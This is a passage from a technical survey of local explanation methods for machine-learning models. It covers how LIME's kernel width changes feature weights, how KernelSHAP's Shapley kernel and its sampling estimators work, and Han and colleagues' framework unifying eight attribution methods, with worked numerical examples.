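For a linear *f*, the coefficient then doesn't depend on the kernel width. It equals *a* times the difference between the average value in the explained bin and the mean of the averages in the other bins. In a given column, the kernel treats all applications outside the explained bin alike, so it can't change the relative weight of those just above the bin and those far below it. The disappearance at a width of 0.53 therefore resulted from the simplified weights and doesn't happen with the default code.

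The number of bins can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. Suppose f is linear with slope a in a column whose values are evenly spread from −10 to 10. With five bins, the bin averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. For a value in the middle bin, the coefficient is zero whatever the value of a, because that bin's average equals the average of the other four. With four bins, a value just above zero falls in a bin with an average of 2.5, and the coefficient is about 3.3 × a. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear f of ten columns, where going from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

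In their formula, the width also cancels for any f that is a sum of separate functions of each column, even if those functions are curved. With bins and default weights, even the cubic would therefore get the same coefficient at every width, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the ridge penalty. The width does change how LIME treats interactions, where the effect of one column depends on another.

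Suppose that having an income in the applicant's range raises f's output by 0.3 for people who are also in her debt range, and lowers it by 0.2 for everyone else. The surrogate has to average the two effects. If m is the share of the neighbourhood in her debt range, the weight on income is:

0.3 × m − 0.2 × (1 − m) = 0.5 × m − 0.2

In the ten-column table above, m is 0.25 without a kernel and 0.27 at the default width, so the weight on income is about −0.07 in both cases. At a width of 0.39, m is 0.90 and the weight is +0.25. Within the applicant's own debt range, her income range helps her, but the default explanation gives it a negative weight.

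Garreau and von Luxburg saw such a sign change in an experiment on wine data, where f was a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model. One coefficient was negative at some widths and positive at others. All the coefficients tended to zero as the width shrank, because only perturbations that matched the explained input in every bin kept significant weight, and these all have the same row of 1s. As the width grew, the coefficients approached the values they would have with no kernel.

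Counting differing columns also gives a high weight to some distant points. An application with the same income range but a completely different debt differs in only one column, so it is weighted heavily even if f behaves quite differently there. In a two-column example, Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a function with a single bump. LIME gave the first column a large coefficient at points far from the bump, where the tree was flat, because those points were aligned with the bump along that column. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such alignments to matter less in tables with many columns.

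Explanations of text also change with kernel width. The library's default width is 25 for text and 0.25 for images because it multiplies the cosine distance by 100 for text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* shows that, in one document, the weight of the word "came" is negative at a width of 0.1 and positive above 0.2, on the scale where the default is 0.25. The default is thus not far from a width at which that word's weight changes sign.

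The same paper derives that at very large widths, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between f's average output on the texts that contain the word and the typical average for the other words. The paper's TF-IDF rule for linear models, which includes a constant factor of about 1.36, also assumes an infinite width, but it closely matched experiments at the default width. So the default kernel apparently matters little for linear text models.

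The general guarantee for text is much weaker than those experiments suggest. The number of perturbations it requires contains the factor exp(10/w²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width, so it doesn't establish whether the usual 5,000 perturbations are enough.

### Choosing a width

Statisticians have long had to choose kernel widths for prediction. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes the usual solution, cross-validation, which holds out part of the data and picks the width that predicts it best. Other methods choose a separate width for each input, balancing the error from averaging over too large an area against the error from using too few points.

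These methods don't carry over easily because LIME has no unknown value to predict. Running f gives f(x) without measurement noise. If f is smooth and samples are unlimited, the line always fits best at the smallest width, where it becomes the tangent. In the cubic example, a search for the highest R² would end with a slope of −3. That slope is useful to someone interested in tiny changes but would be a poor answer for someone considering a change of 3.

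**Large widths.** Garreau and von Luxburg found that coefficients vanish and change sign at small widths, so they recommend large ones and consider the default satisfactory. Large widths also make repeated runs agree more closely, but they remove most of the locality. With no kernel, the coefficient of an income range is the average output of f inside the range minus the average outside it, taken over every combination of the other columns. Two applicants in the same income range would get the same weight for income even if they shared nothing else. This is close to a global explanation, and in the loan example it had the wrong sign.

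Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, let the user choose a target R², then search for the largest kernel width that reaches it. They reason that a wider kernel makes the explanation more stable but the fit worse, so the largest acceptable width is the best compromise. Their search tries random widths first, then uses Bayesian optimisation to pick each new width based on the earlier results. They also drop the ridge penalty, since there is no noise for it to smooth out.

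The method was tested on NHANES I, a health survey with 79 features for 14,407 people, using a model that predicts the risk of death over twenty years. With a target R² of 0.9, an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. Finding the widths took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. The younger person needed a narrower kernel, probably because the model is more curved there, so the two age effects also describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. Both explanations look medically sensible, but two examples are weak evidence that the chosen widths were right.

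The method relies on R² falling steadily as the width grows. Visani and colleagues found this pattern on a small artificial dataset, but it does not hold for the cubic. With a target R² of 0.9, only a sigma of about 0.76 qualifies, and the slope is −2.1. With a target of 0.75, a sigma of 0.91 gives a slope of −1.8, while a sigma of about 7 has the same R² and a slope of +16.7. Because the method prefers larger widths, it would select the second sigma. Checking R² over a grid of widths would reveal the problem but require more runs.

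Gaudel and colleagues found another departure from the pattern when they explained a random forest's predictions about wine. With a width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. R² didn't rise or fall steadily with width, and for the two wines they plotted it never exceeded about 0.6. The ridge penalty, which dominates the fit when the kernel weights are tiny, may account for part of the disagreement with OptiLIME.

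As a remedy, Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, which draws perturbations at distances comparable to the kernel width sigma and weights them equally. For tables, it adds normally distributed noise to the explained input. For images, it fades each patch partly towards black instead of removing it. As sigma shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f rather than zero, so a small width at least has a clear meaning.

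With s-LIME, the user still has to choose the kernel width, sigma. The method can't handle text, because a word can't be partly present. It also fails on random forests when sigma is small. A forest's output is constant over small regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is correct but useless to a reader. For random forests, Gaudel and colleagues suggest a larger sigma or a surrogate made of rules.

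**Reporting a range.** *BayLIME* (2020) compares explanation methods by measuring how much their feature weights change between kernel widths drawn from a stated interval. One could do the same for a single explanation. For the cubic, the slope changes from −1.5 to +3 as sigma goes from 1 to 2, which would give a reader reason to distrust either sign. But a range doesn't give the reader a single answer, and someone must still choose the interval. An interval from 0.5 to 1 would have made the negative sign look reliable.

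Recent work hasn't settled how to choose the kernel width. The 2025 survey *Which LIME should I trust?* lists OptiLIME alongside a method that adapts the kernel while fitting the surrogate and ExplainExplore, an interactive tool that lets the user adjust the width. *Green LIME* describes the choice of a reasonable width as still under discussion, but recommends small widths where f is highly nonlinear. Following that recommendation requires knowing the shape of f near the input, which is often what the user wants to learn from the explanation.

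Researchers still fix the width by hand. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 normally distributed perturbations per input and a width of 0.1, chosen to preserve locality. That width means little without the scale of the columns and the spread of the perturbations, which determine whether it keeps most of the 200 or almost none.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) avoid the kernel. They consider an f that uses one pair of features when a sixth feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. LIME can give weight to the second pair even for an input where only the first matters, because the neighbourhood may include points where the sixth feature is positive. Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse predictions become without each feature, groups inputs with similar losses, and assigns each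 input its group's average losses.

This approach removes the kernel width but requires choosing a clustering method and, for some methods, the number of groups. It also needs true labels and models refitted without each feature, so someone who can only query f can't use it. The result shows how much a feature contributes to predictive accuracy in a region, so an applicant who wants to know whether her income raised or lowered her score would still need another method.

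## KernelSHAP: the same linear fit with Shapley weights

Like LIME, KernelSHAP explains one output of a black-box model f by fitting a linear surrogate with a weighted squared loss, but it has no kernel width to choose. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced LIME's distance kernel with fixed weights that depend only on how many features a perturbation keeps. With these weights, the surrogate's coefficients are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a total among contributors.

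### Shapley values

Suppose several people join a project one after another, and each gets credit for the change in profit when they join. That change can depend on who joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages each person's credit over all possible orders.

To explain a model, we treat the features as the people and the output of f as the profit. Lundberg and Lee use a made-up sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, adding the fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding the cough then lowers it to 2. The fever contributes +5 in this order and −3 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. The cough's Shapley value is also 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

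Let v(S) be the output of f when we keep a set S of the features of the input x and replace the rest with other values, such as averages from the training data. The baseline is the output with every feature replaced. If we restore the features one at a time, in any order, the changes in output add up to f(x) minus the baseline. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders, so the Shapley values have the same sum. If f(x) is 0.20 for a loan applicant and the baseline is 0.55, the Shapley values of her features add up to −0.35.

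### The Shapley kernel

If the explained input has M features and a perturbation keeps s of them, KernelSHAP gives the perturbation this weight:

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With four features, a perturbation that keeps one of them gets a weight of 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the weights that the LIME library would give with its default kernel width for tabular data.

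| Features kept | Number of perturbations | Shapley weight | LIME's default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the explained input) | 1 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.41 |

An infinite weight forces the surrogate to match f exactly on that row. The intercept must therefore equal the baseline, and the intercept plus all the coefficients must equal f(x). Software can impose these two conditions directly instead of computing with infinite weights.

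LIME's weights fall steadily as a perturbation loses features, whereas the Shapley weights fall and then rise again. A perturbation that keeps only one feature gets the same weight as a perturbation that lacks only one. The dip in the middle gets deeper with more features. With ten features, the weight is 1/10 for perturbations that keep one or nine, and 1/700 for those that keep five.

The Shapley kernel therefore doesn't measure closeness to the input, so it isn't a locality kernel in LIME's sense. A KernelSHAP explanation is still about one input, but only because every perturbation combines that input's values with the filled-in ones.

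### Why the fit returns Shapley values

We can see where the weights come from by comparing two features, i and j. If we raise i's coefficient and lower j's by the same amount, the surrogate's output changes only on rows that contain exactly one of the two features. These rows come in pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T is a set of other features.

At the best fit, moving credit in either direction can't reduce the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

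coefficient of i − coefficient of j = weighted average over T of [v(T with i) − v(T with j)]

Each set T gets the Shapley weight of a row that has one more feature than T. With four features, T can be empty, contain either of the two other features, or contain both. The weights of these four sets are 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4, so each size of T has a total weight of 1/4. For any M, every size has the same total weight. This explains the shape of the kernel, in which each set of middling size gets less weight because there are more of them.

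The difference between the Shapley values of i and j is the same average, with every size of T counting equally. The coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, because of the two exact conditions. Since both the total and the differences between entries match, the coefficients are equal to the Shapley values.

Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledge. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a full proof.

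### A product of two features

The effect of the exact conditions is easiest to see with f = z1 × z2, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A linear fit that counts all four rows equally gives:

g = −0.25 + 0.5 × z1 + 0.5 × z2

KernelSHAP gives:

g = 0.5 × z1 + 0.5 × z2

| z1 | z2 | f | Unweighted fit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
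| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The unweighted surrogate is off by 0.25 at the input it explains, and its output is negative when both features are absent. KernelSHAP has an intercept of 0 and matches f exactly on both rows, but it is off by 0.50 on each of the two middle rows. Its total squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the unweighted surrogate.

The unweighted fit and KernelSHAP give the same feature weights here, but with more features the weights can differ. For a product of three features, the unweighted fit gives each feature a weight of 1/4 and predicts 0.50 at the input, where f is 1. KernelSHAP gives each feature a weight of 1/3.

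### What the axioms establish

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley kernel with three properties that they think an explanation should have:

- **Local accuracy:** the surrogate's output at the explained input equals f's.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the explained input gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if we change f so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its credit doesn't fall.

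"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that, once we choose how to fill in removed features, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME's usual kernel and penalty don't produce Shapley values, so its explanations violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

This removes the need to choose a width, but the argument depends on accepting the axioms. Other kernels in the same linear fit also give known solutions from game theory. According to *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a flat kernel gives the least-squares prenucleolus. The weights of 1/4 in the three-feature example are Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect equally over all sets of other features. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*,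 note that Banzhaf values share several of the Shapley value's properties but needn't add up to the difference from the baseline. Someone who doesn't need that sum has less reason to prefer Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the values match human intuition. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the sickness score of 2 between the fever and the cough, and to divide a $5 profit among three men who were paid for the best score any of them achieved. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. However, both tasks involved dividing up a total, which is what Shapley values do, so asking what would happen if the fever went away might have favoured another method.

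### What the values leave out

Without the fever, the patient's sickness score would rise from 2 to 5. The fever's Shapley value of +1 does not show this, because it also reflects the fever's effect on a patient without a cough. A LIME fit with a very narrow kernel would give each symptom a weight of about −3, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either one.

Shapley values don't describe the effect of small changes in a numeric feature either. Lundberg and Lee show that if f is linear and the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient in f times the difference between the feature and its average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets a Shapley value of zero for income, however much f depends on it. Similarly, f(x) = x³ − 3x has a slope of −3 at x = 0, but f(0) and the average of f from −6 to 6 are both 0, so with that average as the baseline,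 the Shapley value of x is 0.

KernelSHAP also does not enforce sparsity. It has no complexity penalty, so every feature that affects f can get a nonzero value, and the explanation of a long document may contain hundreds of words. The SHAP library offers a lasso penalty, but a penalised fit may not return the exact Shapley values.

The most consequential choice left to the user is how to fill in removed features. Suppose f is 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else, regardless of home ownership. Half of the population has a high income and owns a home, and the other half has neither. For a homeowner with a high income, f is 1 and the baseline is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

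| How we fill in removed features | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| From anyone in the population | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only from people who share the kept features | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Filling in the missing features with values from anyone in the population gives all the credit to the feature that f uses. But it also runs f on homeowners with low incomes, who don't exist in this population, and its outputs for them may be meaningless. Filling in values only from people who share the kept features avoids such combinations, but gives half the credit to a feature that f ignores.

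Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, then assume that the features are independent so that they can compute the values with marginal expectations. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP makes this assumption by default. For someone who wants to know which inputs f responds to, marginal expectations seem better, provided that the results don't depend heavily on impossible inputs.

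### Estimating the values from a sample

An exact fit requires f's output on all 2^M rows, which is about a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP instead samples rows with probabilities proportional to their Shapley weights. Heavily weighted rows are sampled more often, so the fit can count all sampled rows equally. The fit still imposes the two exact conditions, so even poor estimates of the Shapley values add up to the right total.

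Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that nearly all the error in these estimates came from random variation between samples rather than systematic bias. They reduced this variation with paired sampling. Whenever the software draws a row, it also uses the opposite row, which keeps only the features that the first removes. On four datasets, KernelSHAP then needed on average one ninth as many samples for the same accuracy.

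Researchers have only recently explained why pairing works so well. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved that paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact values when f contains no interactions among three or more features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extended this to any f by showing that, with enough samples, paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a surrogate with an extra term for every pair of features.

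A more general explanation comes from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split v into an odd part, which changes sign when we swap the kept and removed features, and an even part, which stays the same. The odd part is:

[v(S) − v(all features not in S)] / 2

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Paired sampling fits the odd and even parts separately, so the even part can't distort the estimate. For z1 × z2, the odd part is 0.5 when both features are present, 0 when only one is, and −0.5 when neither is. This is linear in z1 and z2, so a linear surrogate can fit it exactly.

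Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes which rows the software draws. With 100 features, KernelSHAP's probabilities put about 20% of the sample on rows that keep 1 or 99 of them. Leverage SHAP draws every number of kept features equally often, which reduces that share to 2%, and adjusts the weights so that the fit still estimates Shapley values. Musco and Witter prove that its loss is close to the lowest possible with a number of model evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

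In its developers' experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP, which already used pairing. On a dataset on crime in communities, with ten evaluations per feature, the average squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. All three methods did worse when a linear surrogate fitted f badly.

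Newer estimators therefore use more flexible surrogates. Witter and colleagues fit boosted decision trees to the sampled outputs, compute the trees' Shapley values, and correct them using the remaining differences between the trees and f. The error was up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, but with few samples the trees did worse than KernelSHAP. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees only to find important interactions, then fits the odd part with those interactions included. These surrogates serve only to estimate the Shapley values, so the explanation still gives one number per feature.

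The OddSHAP experiments compared these methods with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared error of each as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's on the same data:

| Data | Features | Leverage SHAP | Corrected trees | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cancer | 30 | 1 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime | 101 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

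OddSHAP had the best average rank of the methods tested, though not the lowest error on every dataset. Except on the film reviews, the black-box models in this table were boosted trees, chosen because their exact Shapley values are easy to compute. This probably favours estimators that use trees, so the gains may be smaller for other models. All of these estimators take the filled-in values as given, so more samples can't correct a poor choice of those values.

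The sampling schemes above are fixed before f is evaluated. *ShapleyOG* (2026) instead uses a Gaussian process to choose rows based on the outputs so far.

Users also need to know how accurate their estimate is, but *Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that a single KernelSHAP run gives no indication of the estimate's variance. Covert and Lee had suggested computing several estimates from small batches during the run and using their spread to calculate confidence intervals. Sampling would stop when the largest standard deviation fell below, say, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values.

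*Verified SHAP* computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on Shapley values for neural networks. On three tabular datasets, it reached an accuracy that KernelSHAP couldn't match within the available memory. A single KernelSHAP run was much faster, but repeating it 100 times to measure how much its estimates varied took two to six minutes.

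## The fitting loss: eight attribution methods compared

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a surrogate by minimising squared error, whereas other attribution methods take derivatives of f and seem to fit no surrogate. Different methods often give conflicting results. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the features were in the same order in both explanations.

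Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a linear surrogate to f near the explained input. In their account, the methods disagree because they use different neighbourhoods and losses.

### Local function approximation

Han and colleagues call the common procedure local function approximation. To explain f at an input x, we choose a model class G, a distribution of random noise, a way of combining the noise with x, and a loss. The explanation is the g that solves:

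choose g in G to minimise the average over the noise of loss(f, g, x, noise)

The noise and how it is combined with x define the neighbourhood, so there is no separate kernel. Adding a little normally distributed noise gives inputs close to x. Multiplying x by a random vector of 0s and 1s keeps some features and sets the others to zero.

A valid loss must average to zero if and only if the black-box model f and the surrogate g agree on every perturbation in the neighbourhood. The two models must also take the same kind of input. LIME breaks this second rule when it fits a surrogate with 0/1 inputs to a model that takes incomes or pixels. Han and colleagues say this isn't true function approximation, although they include LIME among the eight methods.

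### Matching outputs or matching slopes

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g. Gradient matching compares their gradients, which are lists of slopes with one slope per feature:

loss = sum over features of (slope of f − slope of g)²

A linear surrogate has the same slopes w everywhere. If we add normal noise to x, the loss is the average squared distance between w and the gradients of f at the perturbations. The mean of a set of lists has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the best surrogate is:

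w = average gradient of f over the perturbations

This is SmoothGrad, an existing method that averages gradients to remove their noise. As the standard deviation of the perturbations shrinks to zero, w becomes the gradient of f at x. Gradients don't depend on the level of f, so gradient matching leaves the surrogate's constant undetermined.

C-LIME uses squared error with the same noise, and for a smooth f and a large sample it returns the same weights as SmoothGrad. Its least-squares weights are the average of f(x + noise) × noise, divided by s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This equals the average gradient by Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution. For example, the cubic x³ − 3x, explained at zero, has slope 3x² − 3, which averages 3s² − 3 under the noise. Weighted least squares gave 1.5 × sigma² − 3 earlier, which is the same value because the variance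 s² was sigma²/2.

In practice the losses still differ. If f is linear, a single gradient gives all its weights, whereas fitting two weights and a constant by squared error requires at least three outputs. But someone who can only query f for outputs must estimate the gradient with extra queries.

The losses also give different weights when f has steps, as decision trees do. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 at an income threshold one unit above the applicant's income, and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit. The slope of f is zero on both sides of the threshold, so gradient matching gives income a weight of 0, while squared error gives it a weight of +0.24 per unit. Gradient matching isn't a valid loss here, because a constant surrogate has zero loss even though it doesn't match f. Han and colleagues' proof that gradient matching is valid integrates the gradient of f, which requires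 f to be smooth.

Gradients can help more when the surrogate is flexible. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) compares neural-network surrogates that guide a search for a function's minimum. Over 117 problems, the search accepted 70% of the surrogates' proposals when the training loss included gradients and 15% when it used outputs alone. A surrogate fitted to outputs alone could match them well and still send the search in a bad direction. A linear surrogate has much less freedom to match the outputs while getting the direction wrong.

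### The eight methods

The table lists the choices that reproduce each method. The last column gives each method's weights for f = 2·x1 − x2 at x = (3, 4), where f = 2. Here, removing a feature means setting it to zero.

| Method | Perturbations | Loss | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | add normal noise | squared error | (2, −1) |
| SmoothGrad | add normal noise | gradient matching | (2, −1) |
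| Plain gradient | add normal noise, shrinking to zero | gradient matching | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | multiply x by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching | (6, −4) |
| Gradient × Input | multiply x by a random number approaching 1 | gradient matching | (6, −4) |
| LIME | keep or remove features, exponential kernel | squared error | (6, −4) |
| KernelSHAP | keep or remove features, Shapley kernel | squared error | (6, −4) |
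| Occlusion | remove one feature at a time | squared error on the drop in output | (6, −4) |

Some methods don't fit the framework. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so its results can't depend on the function alone.

Tan and colleagues proposed a rival framework, GLIME, that also covers LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. It derives SmoothGrad from squared error, consistent with Stein's lemma, and allows features other than the raw inputs, such as image patches. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond input features. Datamodels, for instance, fits a linear surrogate whose inputs are 0s and 1s marking which training examples were used. Each row of data for the surrogate requires retraining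 f, so the method takes far more computation than LIME.

### Slopes and contributions

Both sets of weights in the table describe f = 2·x1 − x2 correctly. The weights (2, −1) give the change in output when each feature rises by one unit, while (6, −4) give the amount each feature's present value adds to the output, compared with a value of zero. Removing x1 lowers the output from 2 to −4, a drop of 6, and removing x2 raises it from 2 to 6.

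Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input also return (6, −4), although they don't remove individual features. They scale the whole input and measure slopes with respect to the scaling factor, which multiplies each feature's slope of f by that feature's value.

Changing the unit or reference input affects slopes and contributions differently. If we record x1 in thousandths of its old unit, its slope falls from 2 to 0.002 but its contribution is still 6. Contributions, unlike slopes, depend on a reference input. If we measure them from (2, 6) instead of zero, they become (2, 2), and x2 now appears to raise the output.

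Han and colleagues prefer methods that pass a test they call model recovery. A method passes if, whenever f belongs to the model class G, the fit returns f for some setting of the noise. For continuous inputs, the methods that add noise pass, and the other five fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend C-LIME, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for data that is already binary. They advise designing a new method with suitable noise for other discrete features, such as number of children, because none of the eight suits them.

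Failing this test is often harmless. Anyone who knows that x is (3, 4) can divide (6, −4) by it element by element and get (2, −1). Han and colleagues also show that the five methods would pass the test on linear models if the surrogate took the perturbed input instead of the noise. But this change would turn Gradient × Input into the plain gradient, which measures something different.

Keep-or-remove methods can fail more seriously on curved models. For example, if f = sin(x) and x = π, the output is 0 whether we keep x or replace it with zero, so these methods give x a weight of 0, although the slope of f at π is −1. More samples can't help, because the perturbations produce only two different inputs, π and 0.

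### The no free lunch theorem

Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G achieves over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation g of f at x, some neighbourhood contains an input where the loss is at least d.

In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the set of points on the line from x to the input where g's loss is largest. g's largest loss on this neighbourhood is therefore its worst-case loss, which is at least d because d is the smallest worst-case loss any available surrogate can achieve.

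Between −6 and 6, even the best straight line misses the cubic x³ − 3x by 54 somewhere, so d is 54 if we measure loss as the absolute gap. The tangent at zero, −3x, misses by 216 at x = 6, so its loss exceeds d on the neighbourhood from 0 to 6. The theorem guarantees that such a neighbourhood exists. But between −0.5 and 0.5 the tangent is never off by more than 0.125, so someone who only cares about changes in x of up to 0.5 from zero can ignore the failure at 6.

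The theorem places no condition on the new neighbourhood, so that neighbourhood may not matter to the user. For a loan model, for example, the worst input may be an applicant who couldn't exist.

The theorem also concerns the maximum loss, whereas the fit minimises the average. Suppose f follows a straight line except at one isolated input, where it is 10 higher. Then d is 5, and every x has a neighbourhood where the line's maximum loss is at least d, yet its average loss there is zero. The proof also doesn't use how well g fits its own neighbourhood, so it doesn't show that a better fit there reduces accuracy elsewhere.

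Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. They are right, but the cubic example supports this more directly, since each kernel width had its own best slope. Specifying the neighbourhood isn't enough either, because two losses can give different weights on the same perturbations, as they did in the income threshold example.

### Three experiments

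Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. One has 2,938 records of countries' health and economic statistics, from which f predicts life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, from which f predicts whether the applicant will avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, then explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

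The first experiment compared the standard software for each method, except C-LIME, with a version built from the framework. The two versions of each method gave very similar explanations. For the life-expectancy network with three hidden layers, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations, and the other five methods formed a second group. These results support the algebra but don't test whether either group's explanations are useful.

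In the second experiment, f and g were both linear regressions. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient returned the weights of f, while the other five methods returned those weights multiplied by the input, as in the worked example. Logistic regressions on the credit data gave similar results.

The third experiment tested whether the explanations identify unimportant features. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much f's prediction changed. If the explanation is good, the change should be small. They also altered the highest-ranked features, which should change the prediction a lot if the explanation is good.

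| How the test altered features | Methods that did best |
|---|---|
| Replaced them with zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input |
| Added normal noise | SmoothGrad, plain gradient |

The result was consistent across datasets, models and both versions of the test. So the type of perturbation in the test determined which methods performed best, and a benchmark that uses only one type can't show that a method is better in general.

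Han and colleagues present this as an illustration of the no free lunch theorem, but the same reversal happens when f is linear, where d is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. For f = 2·x1 − x2 at (1, 4), replacing x2 with zero changes the output by 4, while replacing x1 changes it by only 2. Adding equal-sized noise to each feature changes the output twice as much for x1 as for x2. The two tests rank the features in opposite orders because replacing a feature with zero measures its contribution to the output, while adding noise measures the slope of f along that feature.

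The neural networks may not have been much more complicated than the linear models. On the credit data their accuracy was 75%, compared with 74% for logistic regression, and on life expectancy their squared error was only about 16% lower than that of linear regression. The experiments don't show how the methods compare when f is strongly curved.

### Probabilities, logits and labels

The framework also allows losses designed for classifiers. A linear surrogate fitted to probabilities can output 1.2 or −0.1, which aren't probabilities. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two solutions. One is to fit the surrogate to logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. The other is to pass the surrogate's output through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1, then use a classification loss.

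Both remedies make the weights harder to read. A weight of +1 on the logit scale raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. However, logits can improve the fit. If f is a logistic regression, its logit is linear in its inputs, so a linear surrogate can recover it on the logit scale but not on the probability scale. *LEMON* (2026), a method for inputs that combine several kinds of data, can fit logits for this reason.

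The usual classification loss is cross-entropy. If f gives a probability p and g gives q, it is:

−p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence equals cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on p. The surrogate can't change that term, so the two losses give the same fit. Both penalise errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than squared error does. If p is 0.50 and q is 0.41, the divergence is 0.016. If p is 0.10 and q is 0.01, it is 0.144, nearly nine times as large, although the squared error is the same. Both losses therefore suit users who care about the difference between a 10% risk and a 1% risk.

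*Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* (Peltola, 2018) used the divergence to explain a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. The surrogate was a sparse logistic regression fitted to 1,000 copies of an image with some pixels blanked out. For an 8 that the network had mistaken for a 3, the surrogate removed at most about 85% of the divergence left by a model without features. Peltola repeated the fit for different plausible versions of the network, which showed how uncertain each pixel's weight was. The demonstration covered two images and didn't include a squared-error fit for comparison, so it doesn't show that the divergence gives better explanations.

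*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a single regression tree to the probabilities of several classes. Sokol and Flach object to LIME's separate surrogate for each class because the same image patch may matter for several classes, and the reader then has to reconcile its weights.

A surrogate can also be fitted to f's labels instead of its probabilities. In the film review "Slow start, brilliant ending", f gives more than 0.5 to every perturbation with "brilliant" and to none without it. A surrogate fitted to the labels can reproduce them using only that word, so it gives "slow" a weight of zero. The surrogate fitted to probabilities gave "slow" −0.24. The label surrogate explains why f classified the review as positive, but the probability surrogate is needed to explain why f scored it 0.70 rather than 0.91.

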